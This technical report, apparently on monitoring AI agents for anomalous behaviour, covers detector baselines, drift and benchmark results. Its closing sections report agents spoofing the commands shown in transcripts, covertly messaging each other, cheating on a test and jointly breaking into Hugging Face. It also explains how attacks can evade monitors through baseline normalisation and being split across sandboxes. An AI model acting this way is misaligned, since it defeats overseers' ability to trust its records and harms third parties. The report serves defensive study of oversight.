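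Some of these changes happen without anyone at the company knowing. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers alter the model behind a service without changing the address that customers' programs call. The paper cites a test in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, with no change of version. Tools also change, and *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) lists eight kinds of change, including new web addresses, restructured data and different login procedures. Any of these could make the document agent's calls fail and cause repeated retries, which a detector could flag as unusual.

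A new release usually causes sudden drift. Alerts jump within minutes, and a reviewer can look up what changed, but only if the company keeps change records for prompts and settings and tracks the versions of outside models and services, as *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends. A change in the mix of tasks is more often gradual. If leases grow from 5% of the agent's work to 60% over three months, there may be no jump to investigate. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) warns that counting errors will reveal neither silent updates nor shifting requests, so the monitor has to compare the overall pattern of behaviour with an earlier one.

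### What a new tool did to one detector

In *LumiMAS*, Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an application changes but its detector doesn't. Their detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild records of normal runs. A run that it rebuilds badly gets a high anomaly score. They trained it on a three-agent trip planner, then either reworded an agent's description without changing its meaning or added a weather tool.

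| Version of the trip planner | Problem runs caught | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.950 | 0.791 | 0.250 |
| Description reworded | 0.900 | 0.769 | 0.270 |
| Weather tool added | 1.000 | 0.502 | 0.890 |

With the new tool, the detector caught every problem run, but only because it flagged nearly everything, including 89% of harmless runs. The printed precision of 0.502 looks slightly wrong, since the other figures imply 0.53 if half the runs were harmless, as in the study's standard test sets. Rewording the description made little difference. In a set of 100 harmless runs, it would add two false alarms, which could easily be chance.

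Solomon and colleagues conclude that a new tool calls for retraining, but they report no results for a retrained detector, so the test doesn't show how much of the lost accuracy retraining would restore. They report that training takes about 1.1 hours on an ordinary processor or five minutes on a graphics card. Collecting new data would probably take longer. They simulated over 2,000 normal runs of each application, and the document agent, at 500 sessions a day, would need four days to produce as many.

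### How long the memory should be

An online detector learns the new tool without separate retraining, and how quickly it does so depends on its reference window. At 10,000 data points a day, a window of 250 points covers about 36 minutes. Any behaviour that persists for longer becomes part of the baseline, whether or not it is harmful. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) calls this "baseline normalisation" and warns that it can make statistical monitors less sensitive to persistent anomalies.

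A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose the detector stops flagging a new behaviour once it makes up 5% of the reference window. If the behaviour accounts for a share s of the agent's work, and the window covers a period W, then

time until the detector accepts it = 0.05 × W / s

The table uses s = 20%.

| Reference window | Period covered | Time until acceptance | Alerts before acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
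| 250 points | 36 minutes | 9 minutes | About 12 |
| 10,000 points | 1 day | 6 hours | 500 |
| 70,000 points | 1 week | 42 hours | 3,500 |

These figures are the same for a leak and for a legitimate new tool. With the shortest window, a continuing leak stops raising alerts after nine minutes, probably before anyone has opened the first one. With the longest, the leak keeps raising alerts for almost two days, but a new tool produces 3,500 false alarms. A reviewer who checks ten alerts a day would need nearly a year to get through them. Half-Space Trees differ slightly from this model because they swap their counts in steps, so they accept new behavior all at once.

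A short memory also causes false alarms of its own. If the agent prepares a report at the end of each month, a detector that remembers 36 minutes will find the report new every time. *MemStream* (2021), which describes a detector with an explicit memory of normal data, finds that a larger memory reduces false positives but that too large a memory makes missed anomalies more likely. Its analysis suggests a memory size proportional to

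(spread of the normal data) / (speed of drift)

The baseline therefore needs a long memory if the agent's work is varied and a short one if the work changes quickly. A general-purpose agent's work is often both varied and quick to change, so no single memory length suits it.

One way round this is to run two detectors, one with a short memory and one with a long memory, and compare their results:

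| 36-minute memory | One-week memory | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Flags the window | Flags the window | Something new has just started |
| Doesn't flag it | Flags it | Something new has been going on for a while |
| Flags it | Doesn't flag it | An older routine has returned, such as a weekly report |
| Doesn't flag it | Doesn't flag it | The behaviour is familiar, or it changed too slowly for either detector |

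The second row is the most useful because it would reveal a leak that the short-memory detector has already learned to treat as normal. But the long-memory detector still produces many false alarms after a release, and neither detector can catch a change that takes months.

### Keeping flagged points out of the baseline

*MemStream* adds a point to its memory only if the anomaly score is below a threshold. This would keep the document agent's 40 file reads out of the baseline if the detector flagged them. A leak that scores just below the threshold would still be added, and *Streaming Anomaly Detection* (2023), a thesis that includes the same method, warns that such entries can poison the memory.

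False alarms are a bigger problem for this approach. If the detector wrongly flags a window because it contains a new tool, the program excludes that window from the baseline. The next window with the tool then looks just as strange, so the false alarm repeats indefinitely. An online detector that started with the trip planner's 89% false positive rate would go on learning only from the 11% of harmless runs that still resembled the old behaviour.

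Excluding flagged windows can also gradually lower the threshold. Suppose the monitor sets each day's threshold at the score that 0.1% of the previous day's accepted windows exceeded. On the first day, it flags and discards the top 0.1%. The next threshold is calculated from the remaining windows, so it is lower and flags about 0.2% of harmless windows. After a month, the monitor flags about 3%, or 300 windows a day instead of 10. To prevent this, the developer can calculate the threshold from all the scores, including flagged ones, though an undetected leak can then raise the threshold.

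A reviewer can stop false alarms from recurring by marking them as harmless. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a system that detects when an agent departs from its expected role. The system turns prompts that users mark as false positives into new examples of normal behaviour, then tests the old and new sets of examples against each other. This should work for ten alerts a day but not for 3,500, unless the reviewer can clear all the alerts about one tool at once.

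Another option is to treat a surge of alerts as a sign of drift. *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms* describes how iForestASD, the isolation forest that retrains on a sliding window, updates its model when the share of anomalies passes a limit. That would end the false alarms after a release, but an attack that produces thousands of unusual actions would also trigger an update, and the detector would learn to treat the attack as normal.

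### Frozen baselines and separate baselines

An adversary can shift a live baseline by making each day's activity slightly stranger than the last. A frozen baseline, which the program saves once and never updates, doesn't shift this way.

Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, tested a frozen baseline on a simulated agent with six tools. The share of calls to medium-risk tools rose from 20% in the first 50 steps to 70% in the last 50 of a 300-step run. No single call broke a rule, so a monitor that only enforced rules would have raised no alert. But the agent's deviation score, measured against a snapshot of the first 50 steps, rose from 0.154 to 0.217. The score includes a risk rating for each tool, so it is above zero even without drift. A live baseline covering only the latest 50 steps would have moved with the agent.

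A frozen baseline cannot adapt to legitimate changes. In the original Half-Space Trees experiments, the version with fixed counts did worse than guessing when the traffic switched from email to web. It therefore makes more sense to use the live detector for alerts on single windows and to compare each day's work as a whole with the snapshot. If the gap grows, someone has to find out why and decide whether to save a new snapshot. This safeguard fails if that person approves every change without reviewing it.

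Keeping a separate baseline for each agent or task helps the monitor judge actions, such as emails to outsiders, that are routine in one task and odd in another. But splitting the data makes each baseline slower to build. If 20 tasks share the 10,000 daily points equally, a window of 250 points covers half a day instead of 36 minutes. A task that produces five points a day would take 50 days to fill its window. The monitor also needs to know which task the agent is doing. If the agent supplies that information, an attacker who controls the agent could report whichever task makes a theft look most ordinary.

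### Restarting after a release

When the company knows a change is coming, it can discard the old baseline. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a strict version of this for agents whose provider releases a new model. The company suspends the agent, clears the stored behaviour, builds a new baseline and restarts the agent only after it passes validation. According to the paper, a monitor still using the old baseline would raise spurious alarms or, worse, give a false sense of coverage.

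Not every release needs a full restart. *RADE* (2026) suggests running a fixed set of requests through both versions and measuring how often the outcome changes:

D = share of requests for which the old and new versions choose different outcomes

The outcomes are broad types, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. If 60 of 500 test requests end differently, D is 12%, and a reviewer can read those 60. The measure misses changes within a type. If both versions of the document agent send an email but only the new one copies in an outsider, D doesn't change. Comparing the tool calls too would be better for a monitor.

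Restarting the baseline can't help with silent updates, because nobody knows when to restart. It also erases what the detector has learned about rare but legitimate work, such as month-end reports. And if an attacker already controls the agent on the day of the release, the new baseline will include the attack.

### The first hours

After a restart, or when an agent is new, there is no baseline. Half-Space Trees don't score their first 250 points. Collecting those points takes 36 minutes for the document agent but five days for an agent that produces 50 points a day. Even a full window may not cover the agent's normal behaviour. If the agent spends its first 36 minutes searching and summarising, its first email will look strange.

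A per-session baseline has to relearn normal behaviour in every session, so it can't score the earliest events. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) tested one that starts scoring at the 20th event. It covered 61% of events in sessions of about 51 calls, but only 10% in sessions of about 20. Shavit also tested a baseline built from the same user's earlier sessions, which avoids the relearning but isn't available for new users. Some agents don't run long enough to have their own baseline. Help Net Security quotes a security chief's example of AI activity that lasts just 30 seconds on a virtual machine. For such agents, the only practical baseline is one shared by all agents that do the same job.

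In the meantime, the company can rely on written rules and have a person approve every email to an outsider. It can also start the detector with records from a test environment, but those contain test recipients, so every real client will look new. Whatever data the company uses, someone should read it first, because the detector will treat any leak during the start-up period as normal. Reading 250 five-action windows is manageable. If the baseline is a frozen snapshot, the detector would keep treating an overlooked leak as normal until someone replaced the snapshot.

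### Who decides what is normal

In a survey Abnormal AI published in November 2026, 43.6% of respondents said they find it hard to define normal behaviour for their agents, according to IT Brew. The vendor surveyed 525 cybersecurity professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees.

Help Net Security reports that about two in five respondents rated their organisations very or extremely effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for agents. Yet only about half said they kept baselines for AI agents at all, compared with 76.2% for user sign-ins. These figures are self-reported, and nobody checked whether the baselines worked.

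Patricia Titus, a field security chief at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that companies often don't fully know which agents they have. She recommends listing all of them and giving each one an owner who sets its baseline. The document agent's owner would also need advance notice of releases and the authority to clear false alarms and approve new snapshots.

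## What tests on AI agents have found

Six studies have tested anomaly detectors on the work of AI agents. The researchers trained some detectors without labels, some on normal examples only, and some with labelled anomalies. They trained each detector once on a stored dataset and did not update it during the test, so none of them learned online.

The formula for the F1 score, which most of the studies report, uses precision P and recall R, the share of real problems that the detector catches:

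F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect detector has an F1 score of 1, but a useless one that flags everything can also score fairly high. Its recall is 1 and its precision equals π, the share of anomalies in the test set, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). That is 0.67 if half the test cases are anomalies.

### Detectors without labels

In *AegisUI*, Uddin and Hajira (2026) tested three detectors that needed different amounts of labelling on the same data. The data describes screens that an agent builds for a user, including their buttons, forms and links to databases. They generated 3,000 harmless descriptions and altered harmless ones to make 1,000 attacks. In some attacks, for example, a button labelled "View invoice" deletes the user's account. They turned each description into 18 numbers, such as the counts of components and sensitive words.

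The detector trained without labels was an isolation forest of 300 trees. It caught 87 of the 200 attacks in the test set and flagged about 28 of the 600 harmless screens. Its F1 was 0.552, compared with 0.40 for flagging everything. A quarter of its training data was attacks, which may have made attacks look less unusual than they would in a real agent's log.

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) reports a test closer to the document agent's situation because it used the steps agents take to complete a task. Advani computed a text embedding for each step, averaged the embeddings over each trace and applied standard detectors to the averages. An isolation forest scored 0.53, and a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the data, scored 0.55. Flagging every trace would have scored 0.63. The forest's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 78% of harmless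 traces but only 70% of anomalous ones, which is worse than guessing. The best standard method, a type of autoencoder, scored 0.69.

Advani blames the averaging of embeddings, which dilutes the signal from a single bad step, so the result is stronger evidence against averaged embeddings than against isolation forests. In the AegisUI test, an isolation forest had an AUROC of 0.822 with 18 hand-picked features. The two datasets are too different for a direct comparison, but the gap suggests that a developer should work on the features before replacing the isolation forest.

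### Detectors that learn from normal examples

Uddin and Hajira trained their second detector, an autoencoder, only on harmless screens, so a company using this method would have to pay someone to check its training data. The autoencoder caught 147 of the 200 attacks and flagged 39 of the 600 harmless screens, for an F1 of 0.762. The improvement over the isolation forest could come from the clean training data, the different model or both.

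**Trajectory Guard**, Advani's own detector, compares a trace with the user's request. One neural network compresses the request, and another reads the steps in order and compresses them. Training makes the two results more similar when the request and trace match and less similar when they don't. It also teaches the second network to rebuild the steps. The detector needs the request, which a gateway may not record.

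Advani trained the detector on 5,752 normal traces. To make anomalies, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into other normal traces, such as closing a music app midway through a search for new songs. Advani used labelled examples of these anomalies to choose the threshold with the best F1, so the method still needs some labels. F1 was 0.88 on traces written as plain-language commands, 0.94 on structured tool calls and 0.92 overall.

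Trajectory Guard took 32 milliseconds per trace on a graphics card and 161 on an ordinary processor. AI judges took 556 to 734 milliseconds, but the best of them scored 0.95, so Trajectory Guard's advantage is speed rather than accuracy. The judges were inexpensive models from 2024 and 2025, and a current one would probably do better.

The overall precision and recall imply a false positive rate of about 5%. At that rate, the document agent's 500 daily sessions would produce about 25 false alarms a day. The detector also did worse on long traces. Its F1 was 0.96 on traces of two to five steps and 0.87 on traces of eleven or more, and the document agent's leak, at 41 steps, would fall in the second group.

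Advani also tested the detector on two outside collections, where its recall was 0.86 for attacks and 0.92 for failures by teams of agents. Neither test included normal traces, so a detector that flagged everything would have had a recall of 1. It should be possible to measure false positives on RAS-Eval, the dataset the attacks came from, because the study of content features described earlier used 605 normal sessions from it.

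*SKYNET* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) represents each run as a graph, with a node for each step and links for the order of steps, handoffs between agents and the flow of data. The researchers trained two neural networks on 4,494 normal runs and altered copies of them. Some copies contained harmless changes, such as swapping two independent steps. Others broke one rule of normal work, for instance by adding a long string of retries. The detector groups normal runs into 150 clusters and scores a new run by its squared distance from the nearest cluster centre, so a high score means the run is unusual.

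Skynet caught 89% of 808 anomalous runs and raised five false alarms in 562 normal runs, a false positive rate of 0.89%. That is the lowest rate among the detectors here that were trained on normal examples, but with so few false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2%.

A bigger concern is that the normal runs came from one collection and the anomalies from three others, so Skynet could have learned to recognise the collection instead of the misbehaviour. That could explain why it caught every anomaly in two of the three collections, including subtle mistakes such as misjudging progress. Zhang and colleagues removed text and some clues about length from the data for several rival detectors, but other differences between collections could remain. Scoring normal runs from the same collections as the anomalies would be a fairer test.

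The third collection, ATBench, was harder. Skynet's recall there was 83% overall and 74% for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Zhang and colleagues say these runs closely resemble normal ones and suggest adding checks on content.

The experiments also suggest that a single reference point may not be enough to represent normal behaviour. Using one in place of the 150 clusters cut recall from 95% to 66%. The 95% comes from a second run of the full system. Its recall in the main test, on the same data, was 89%, so a difference of a few points between versions of the system means little.

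Skynet can update a run's score after every step. Each update took an average of 5 milliseconds at step 1 and 105 milliseconds at step 20. Zhang and colleagues do not report how early in a run Skynet detects a problem.

Liu and colleagues built TraceAegis to learn rules from normal traces. It works out which tools normally follow which, then has a language model summarise the conditions for each step, such as "knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics". It flags a new trace if the order of its tool calls is unfamiliar or the conditions don't hold.

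The TraceAegis study tested its anomaly detector on two simulated agents, one that directs patients to hospital departments and one that handles purchase requests. Half of the anomalies had tool calls in an unfamiliar order, and the other half had a familiar order but the wrong content. With the language model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis had an F1 of 0.965 on the hospital agent and 0.932 on the purchasing agent, while DeepSeek-V3 alone scored 0.850 and 0.842. TraceAegis's scores fell to 0.814 and 0.739 with a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B. The study compared TraceAegis only with language models, so it doesn't show whether a statistical detector that needs less computation would have done as well.

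In a separate exercise at a technology company, staff attacked an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 disruptions to the agent's sequence of calls. In one case, a hidden instruction in a public code repository made the agent write its report before it finished testing. Liu and colleagues give no false positive rate for this exercise.

All three agents follow nearly fixed procedures, so departures are easy to recognise. TraceAegis caught only 35% of the anomalies when Zhang and colleagues ran it on ATBench, whose runs are more varied. The document agent chooses its own steps and is probably more like the agents in ATBench.

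**LumiMAS.** Solomon and colleagues tested their autoencoders on seven applications, each with its own team of agents. They used labelled failures to choose the threshold, and half of the runs in each test set contained a failure. The table covers the five applications built with CrewAI, a platform for teams of agents. It compares a judge based on GPT-4o to the LumiMAS version that combines the agents' text with execution data, such as running time.

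| Failure | LumiMAS F1 | LumiMAS false positive rate | AI judge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions on a web page | 0.941 | 6% | 0.681 |
| Malicious instructions in the request | 0.803 | 24% | 0.750 |
| False statements by the model | 0.733 | 12% | 0.332 |
| Biased answers | 0.661 | 33% | 0.909 |
| A poisoned database | 0.536 | 65% | 0.814 |

On biased answers, LumiMAS did no better than flagging everything, which would score 0.67, and it did worse on the poisoned database. The web page attack was easier to detect because it sent the agents through a series of misleading links, which changed their sequence of steps. A poisoned database changes the facts but leaves that sequence much the same. The document agent's quieter leak also changes the sequence little.

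Across these five applications, LumiMAS had an average F1 of 0.754, a false positive rate of 27% and a decision time of 0.057 seconds. These averages count three kinds of malicious request separately. With a 27% false positive rate, LumiMAS would raise about 130 false alarms a day on the document agent. A language model that reviewed the flagged runs removed about 60% of the false alarms, which would still leave more than 50 a day.

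### Detectors that learn from labelled anomalies

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with four billion parameters to find the first wrong step in a trace. They made anomalous traces by changing one step in a normal trace and having another model continue from the mistake. The dataset has 63,484 traces, half of them anomalous, and they set aside a tenth for testing.

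TrajAD's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for normal and anomalous traces, was 0.818, compared with 0.704 for the best untrained model. TrajAD also correctly identified the faulty step and its content in 54% of cases, while no untrained model exceeded 10%. Locating the error would save a reviewer time, but TrajAD's training depended on tens of thousands of labelled mistakes.

Uddin and Hajira's third detector, a random forest, was also trained on labelled attacks, which makes it a supervised classifier, unlike the unsupervised forests. It caught 148 of the 200 attacks, only one more than the autoencoder, but it flagged three harmless screens, compared with the autoencoder's 39. In that test, the labels mainly reduced false alarms. Neither this result nor TrajAD's is evidence that an unsupervised forest works, because such a forest is trained without labels.

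The table lists the results beside the F1 score that flagging everything would get on the same test set. Most of the false positive rates are calculated from published precision and recall.

| Detector | Labels used | F1 | F1 for flagging everything | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest, AegisUI data | None | 0.552 | 0.40 | 5% |
| Isolation forest, Trajectory Guard data | None | 0.53 | 0.63 | 78% |
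| Autoencoder, AegisUI data | Normal examples | 0.762 | 0.40 | 6.5% |
| Trajectory Guard | Normal examples, plus anomalies for the threshold | 0.92 | 0.63 | 5% |
| Skynet | Normal examples | 0.941 | 0.74 | 0.9% |
| TraceAegis, clinic agent | Normal examples | 0.965 | 0.67 | 3% |
| TraceAegis, purchasing agent | Normal examples | 0.932 | 0.67 | 7% |
| LumiMAS | Normal examples, plus anomalies for the threshold | 0.754 | 0.67 | 27% |
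| Random forest, AegisUI data | Normal and anomalous examples | 0.843 | 0.40 | 0.5% |
| TrajAD | Normal and anomalous examples | 0.818 (macro) | 0.33 (macro) | Not reported |

### The missing test of online forests

None of the six studies tests Half-Space Trees, Online Isolation Forest, a Robust Random Cut Forest or a Mondrian Pólya forest on agent traces. The two isolation forests in the table were trained on a stored batch, and one of them scored screens instead of actions. Cho and colleagues' unsupervised score for coding agents uses more relevant data, but it isn't a forest, and the study counted failed tasks as anomalies.

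The online forests' results on sensors and network traffic don't show whether the forests work on agents. A network attack often produces thousands of similar connections, while the document agent's quieter leak is one email. An agent's behaviour also changes with every request, unlike a factory sensor's. A company would have to test the forests on its own logs to find out whether they work.

### How a test can flatter a detector

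Artificial anomalies are often too easy to detect. An agent that closes the music app while looking for songs is behaving oddly, but an attacker would choose steps that fit the task. GPT-5 may also word its inserted steps differently from the original agent, and a detector that works from embeddings could pick up the difference. Advani acknowledges that relying on such anomalies risks circularity. In the AegisUI data, one type of attack adds 6 to 12 layers of nesting and up to 40 filler components to a screen. The random forest caught all of these in the test set, but had the most trouble with attacks that changed only a button or two.

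Training and test data can also share templates. TrajAD's dataset contains each anomalous trace and the normal trace it came from, and the paper doesn't say whether both went to the same side of the split. If they didn't, the model could have memorised an original in training and then recognised the altered step in the test. It is somewhat reassuring that TrajAD's macro-F1 on tasks in simulated physical environments was almost the same when the researchers left all of those tasks out of training (0.831) as when they included them (0.838). But the same procedure produced the mistakes in every domain, so the model may partly have learned to recognise that procedure.

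The share of anomalies in the test data affects the results even more. In Trajectory Guard's main test, 46% of traces were anomalous and the F1 was 0.92. If 1% had been anomalous, the same recall and false positive rate would have given a precision of 16% and an F1 of 0.27.

AUROC doesn't show how low a detector's precision will be when attacks are rare. The isolation forest and random forest in the AegisUI test had AUROCs of 0.822 and 0.952, but if 1% of screens were attacks, their precision at the tested thresholds would be about 9% and 60%.

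### How the order of a stream changes the result

Anyone testing an online detector also has to choose the order of the records. In *Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks*, Youssef (2026) measured how much that choice matters. The current version of the paper replaces the May and June 2026 versions, after an audit found that they had misdescribed the detector being tested.

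Youssef arranged 1.6 million records of network traffic from five days into two streams, one in the original time order and the other taking a record from each day in turn. The last 15% of each stream served as the test set. The two test sets shared only a third of their records, and attacks made up 68% of the first and 25% of the second.

The ranking of two detectors, ECOD and a streaming detector, reversed. The table gives their average precision, which summarises precision at each point in the ranked list where an attack appears. A random ranking scores about the same as the share of attacks. ECOD, which looks for extreme values in each feature, had trained on traffic labelled harmless, while the streaming detector had no labels.

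| Test records | Random ranking | Streaming detector | ECOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order, full test set | 0.682 | 0.728 | 0.755 |
| Days in turn, full test set | 0.252 | 0.545 | 0.419 |
| Original order, shared records only | 0.777 | 0.906 | 0.844 |
| Days in turn, shared records only | 0.777 | 0.900 | 0.850 |

On the 78,000 records in both test sets, the streaming detector did better in both orders. Youssef concludes that the reversal came from which records were in the test set, not from the order in which the detector learned. That conclusion assumes that the order matters no more for the other records than for the shared ones, which Youssef didn't test. Moving the start of the test set also changed which detector did better. In the original order, ECOD did better at three of seven starting points.

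In the same study, Half-Space Trees had an average precision of 0.589 with the data in its original order, below the 0.682 of a random ranking. With the days mixed, three runs with different random cuts scored 0.514, 0.427 and 0.359. The data had 84 features, far more than in the algorithm's original tests, and attacks were so common that they would have filled the reference window. Either could explain the poor result, so it is weak evidence about how the method would do on an agent with 11 features and rare leaks. The scores varied too much between runs for one run to be enough to judge a forest of 25 trees.

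Developers can easily make the same mistake with agent logs. If they mix sessions from January and June to get a stream of convenient length, a tool released in June appears from the start, and the test no longer shows how the detector handles the release.

### A test protocol

A company could test a detector on the document agent as follows:

1. Save six weeks of traces with their original times, including any release that happened in that period. Use the first two weeks to choose features and settings and the last four for the test. Don't shuffle sessions or mix in normal traces from another agent.
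2. Stage about 50 different leaks by running the real agent in a test environment. Include quiet ones, such as a single email to a new address, as well as bursts of file reads. Make sure that the test environment leaves no telltale signs, such as special folder names, and keep all variants of one leak out of the first two weeks.
3. Make 50 copies of the four-week stream and insert one leak into each, at a random time. This keeps leaks as rare as they would be in practice but still provides enough of them to measure recall.
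4. Replay each copy in time order. The detector must score each action before learning from it, using only what a live monitor would know at that point.
5. Fix the alert budget in advance, at ten alerts a day for example, and set the threshold from the first two weeks of scores. Don't choose the threshold that gives the best F1 on the staged leaks.
6. Repeat everything with several random seeds and at least one other test period. Run a frozen copy of the detector and a simple rule, such as flagging every new recipient, on the same streams.

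Replaying four weeks of the agent's work takes about 23 seconds at the 12,000 points a second that Tan and colleagues reported for Half-Space Trees, so replaying all 50 copies takes about 20 minutes.

The results should include the share of leaks caught (recall), the number of alerts each day and the precision. Staged leaks can be too few or too similar for a precise estimate of recall. If the detector catches 40 of 50, its true recall for leaks of that kind could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. A reviewer also needs to read a sample of the other alerts, because the original log may contain a real problem that nobody had noticed.

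Detection delay is the number of actions between the start of a leak and the first alert. It is easily confused with computing time. Youssef found that the earlier versions of the stream study had reported a count of records as latency in milliseconds. For the document agent, an alert on the seventh file read has a delay of six actions and leaves time to stop the email. An alert just after the email has a delay of 41 actions. The company should therefore also report how many leaks the detector caught before any data left the company.

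## When harmful behaviour is not rare

Every detector covered so far ranks behaviour by how unusual it is, on the assumption that harmful behaviour is unusual too. Bayes' rule makes the assumption explicit:

P(harm | x) = P(x | harm) × P(harm) / P(x)

An unsupervised detector estimates only P(x), how common behaviour x is. The chance that x is harmful also depends on P(x | harm), how often harm takes that form. Suppose 10% of the document agent's windows include an email to a known client and 0.1% include a read from a new folder. If harmful windows contain either one equally often, the new folder is 100 times as likely to indicate harm. But if thieves have taken over a client's account, and harmful windows contain client emails 200 times as often as reads from new folders, the client email is twice as likely to indicate harm, even though the detector still ranks the new folder as more suspicious.

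Anomaly detection treats unusual behaviour as a sign of harm, an assumption that can fail in four ways. Unusual behaviour may be harmless, harm may come from ordinary actions, it may be spread over many small steps, or a whole group of agents may misbehave together.

### Harmless novelty

Snowflake's reviewers found authorised work behind 92% of the sessions they examined, but their detector flagged signs of attack, not novelty. The MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) benchmark tests novelty directly. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. To build it, they trained their own guard models, which are classifiers that label conversations safe or unsafe. They left seven kinds of failure out of the training data, then tested the guard models on those seven. They set each monitor's threshold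 so that it flagged 1% of familiar kinds of safe conversation.

A guard built on Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model from Google, caught 91% of familiar unsafe conversations but an average of only 31% across the seven unfamiliar kinds. The researchers then added two measures of unfamiliarity. Perplexity is high when a language model finds the words of a conversation hard to predict. Mahalanobis distance measures how far the guard's internal activations lie from their average on safe training conversations, allowing for their normal spread. The combined score was

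guard score + λ × unfamiliarity

with λ as large as possible without reducing the share of familiar unsafe conversations caught. The averages in the table cover only the unfamiliar failures, so they are lower than the study's published averages of 38.8% and 45.7%, which also count the familiar ones.

| Unfamiliar failure | Caught by the guard | Caught with both measures added |
|---|---|---|
| Tricking the model into breaking its rules | 46.3% | 70.0% |
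| Secret long-term planning by the model | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Lying about failed or missing tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hiding tool calls from the user | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 39.2% |

So unfamiliarity carries some information about harm, and adding it takes little compute. In another model family, the best combination built on a model with 1.5 billion parameters did at least as well as a guard about 20 times larger that did not use unfamiliarity.

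But the monitors almost always missed the three failures most relevant to agents. The hidden tool calls include sending a user's data to outsiders, much like the document agent's leak. Mahalanobis distance on its own raised detection of these to only 8.5%. Perplexity, like a session's average surprisal, is averaged over the whole conversation, so a few odd words in a long one barely change it.

To measure false alarms, Feng and colleagues translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili. The guard alone flagged none of them, but with Mahalanobis distance added it flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the distance measure's training data cut this to 7.6%, and the monitor still caught as many unsafe conversations on average. A reviewer who recognises one kind of harmless novelty may therefore prevent most of the false alarms it causes by adding a few examples. Even so, 7.6% is over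 seven times the target rate, and a working agent encounters new clients, tools and tasks every week. Another limitation is that MOOD tests conversations rather than live streams of actions.

### Harm through ordinary actions

Suppose the document agent sends a regular client an invoice with the wrong bank details. The tool, recipient, timing and length are normal, so the window gets the same vector and score as one with a correct invoice. Detecting the error requires checking the bank details against the company's records.

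Agents can also make a harmful action look ordinary in the record. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an outside research organisation, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that some of the agents found a way to display one command in their transcript while running another. In one trial, the transcript showed a command that should have printed "REAL", but the output was "SPOOFTEST".

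METR found clear evidence of such substitutions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the cases it found were small tests, and the preparations were visible in the transcripts. But after those preparations, a detector reading the transcript would have scored a harmless command that never ran. This is another reason to keep a separate log outside the agent's reach.

### Harm spread over many small steps

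Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack made up of many thousands of actions, launched from a large number of short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments). The company's log of the attack contains more than 17,000 events. Some of the steps resembled normal use. For example, the break-in started with a malicious dataset, and customers upload datasets to the site all the time.

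A monitor can detect an attack from many small signals if it adds the related ones together. Suppose each step of an attack raises the anomaly score by 0.2 standard deviations, which is far too little to notice. If the scores vary independently, the total over n steps is 0.2√n standard deviations above normal, or 4 after 400 steps. But if the attacker divides the 400 steps equally among 100 sandboxes and the monitor adds up each sandbox separately, each total is only 0.4 standard deviations above normal.

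Hugging Face says that correlating several signals exposed the attack. For the document agent, the equivalent would be to add up scores by destination or folder as well as by session, so that a thief couldn't reset the total by starting a new session.

### Harm common to a whole group

The agents in the July incident were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through a specified flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended them to work in isolation. Some tasks were impossible, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found they could exchange messages through a shared store of software packages by creating folders whose names contained the messages. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

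METR counted 533 agents that had been on this message board for at least four hours before the attack. Over 90% of them took part. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack. These figures are approximate, because METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and found mistakes in their work.

METR's account doesn't include a test of an anomaly detector, so the effect on one has to be inferred. Suppose a detector had learned normal behaviour only from the agents on the board, and the attack made up the same 60% of their actions. About 150 of the 250 points in a Half-Space Trees reference window would then have come from the attack, and further attack actions would have looked normal. An agent that kept to its assigned task could have looked anomalous.

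The detector might still have raised alerts early on. About 20% of the agents on the board were already taking part when one of them found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, at around 04:40 on 11 July. Under the simple model in the section on baselines, a detector with a one-day memory stops flagging a behaviour with a 20% share after about six hours. Participation kept rising, so the detector would probably have stopped sooner.

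A different baseline might have kept the attack visible:

- **All agents taking the test.** If 20,000 agents ran, the 700 attackers made up only 3.5% of them. Their share of the recorded actions could have been higher, since some agents ran for days.
- **Agents doing unrelated work.** An agent that summarises contracts has no reason to look for Hugging Face passwords.
- **Hugging Face's normal traffic.** Here the attack was unusual, and the company's own anomaly detection did bring it to light.

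Earlier runs of the same test would have made a poor baseline, because they would have contained harmful behaviour from before the attack began. OpenAI researchers told METR in interviews that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. METR estimates that in the part of the package store that housed the main board, over 90% of the entries other than messages also came from attempts to cheat.

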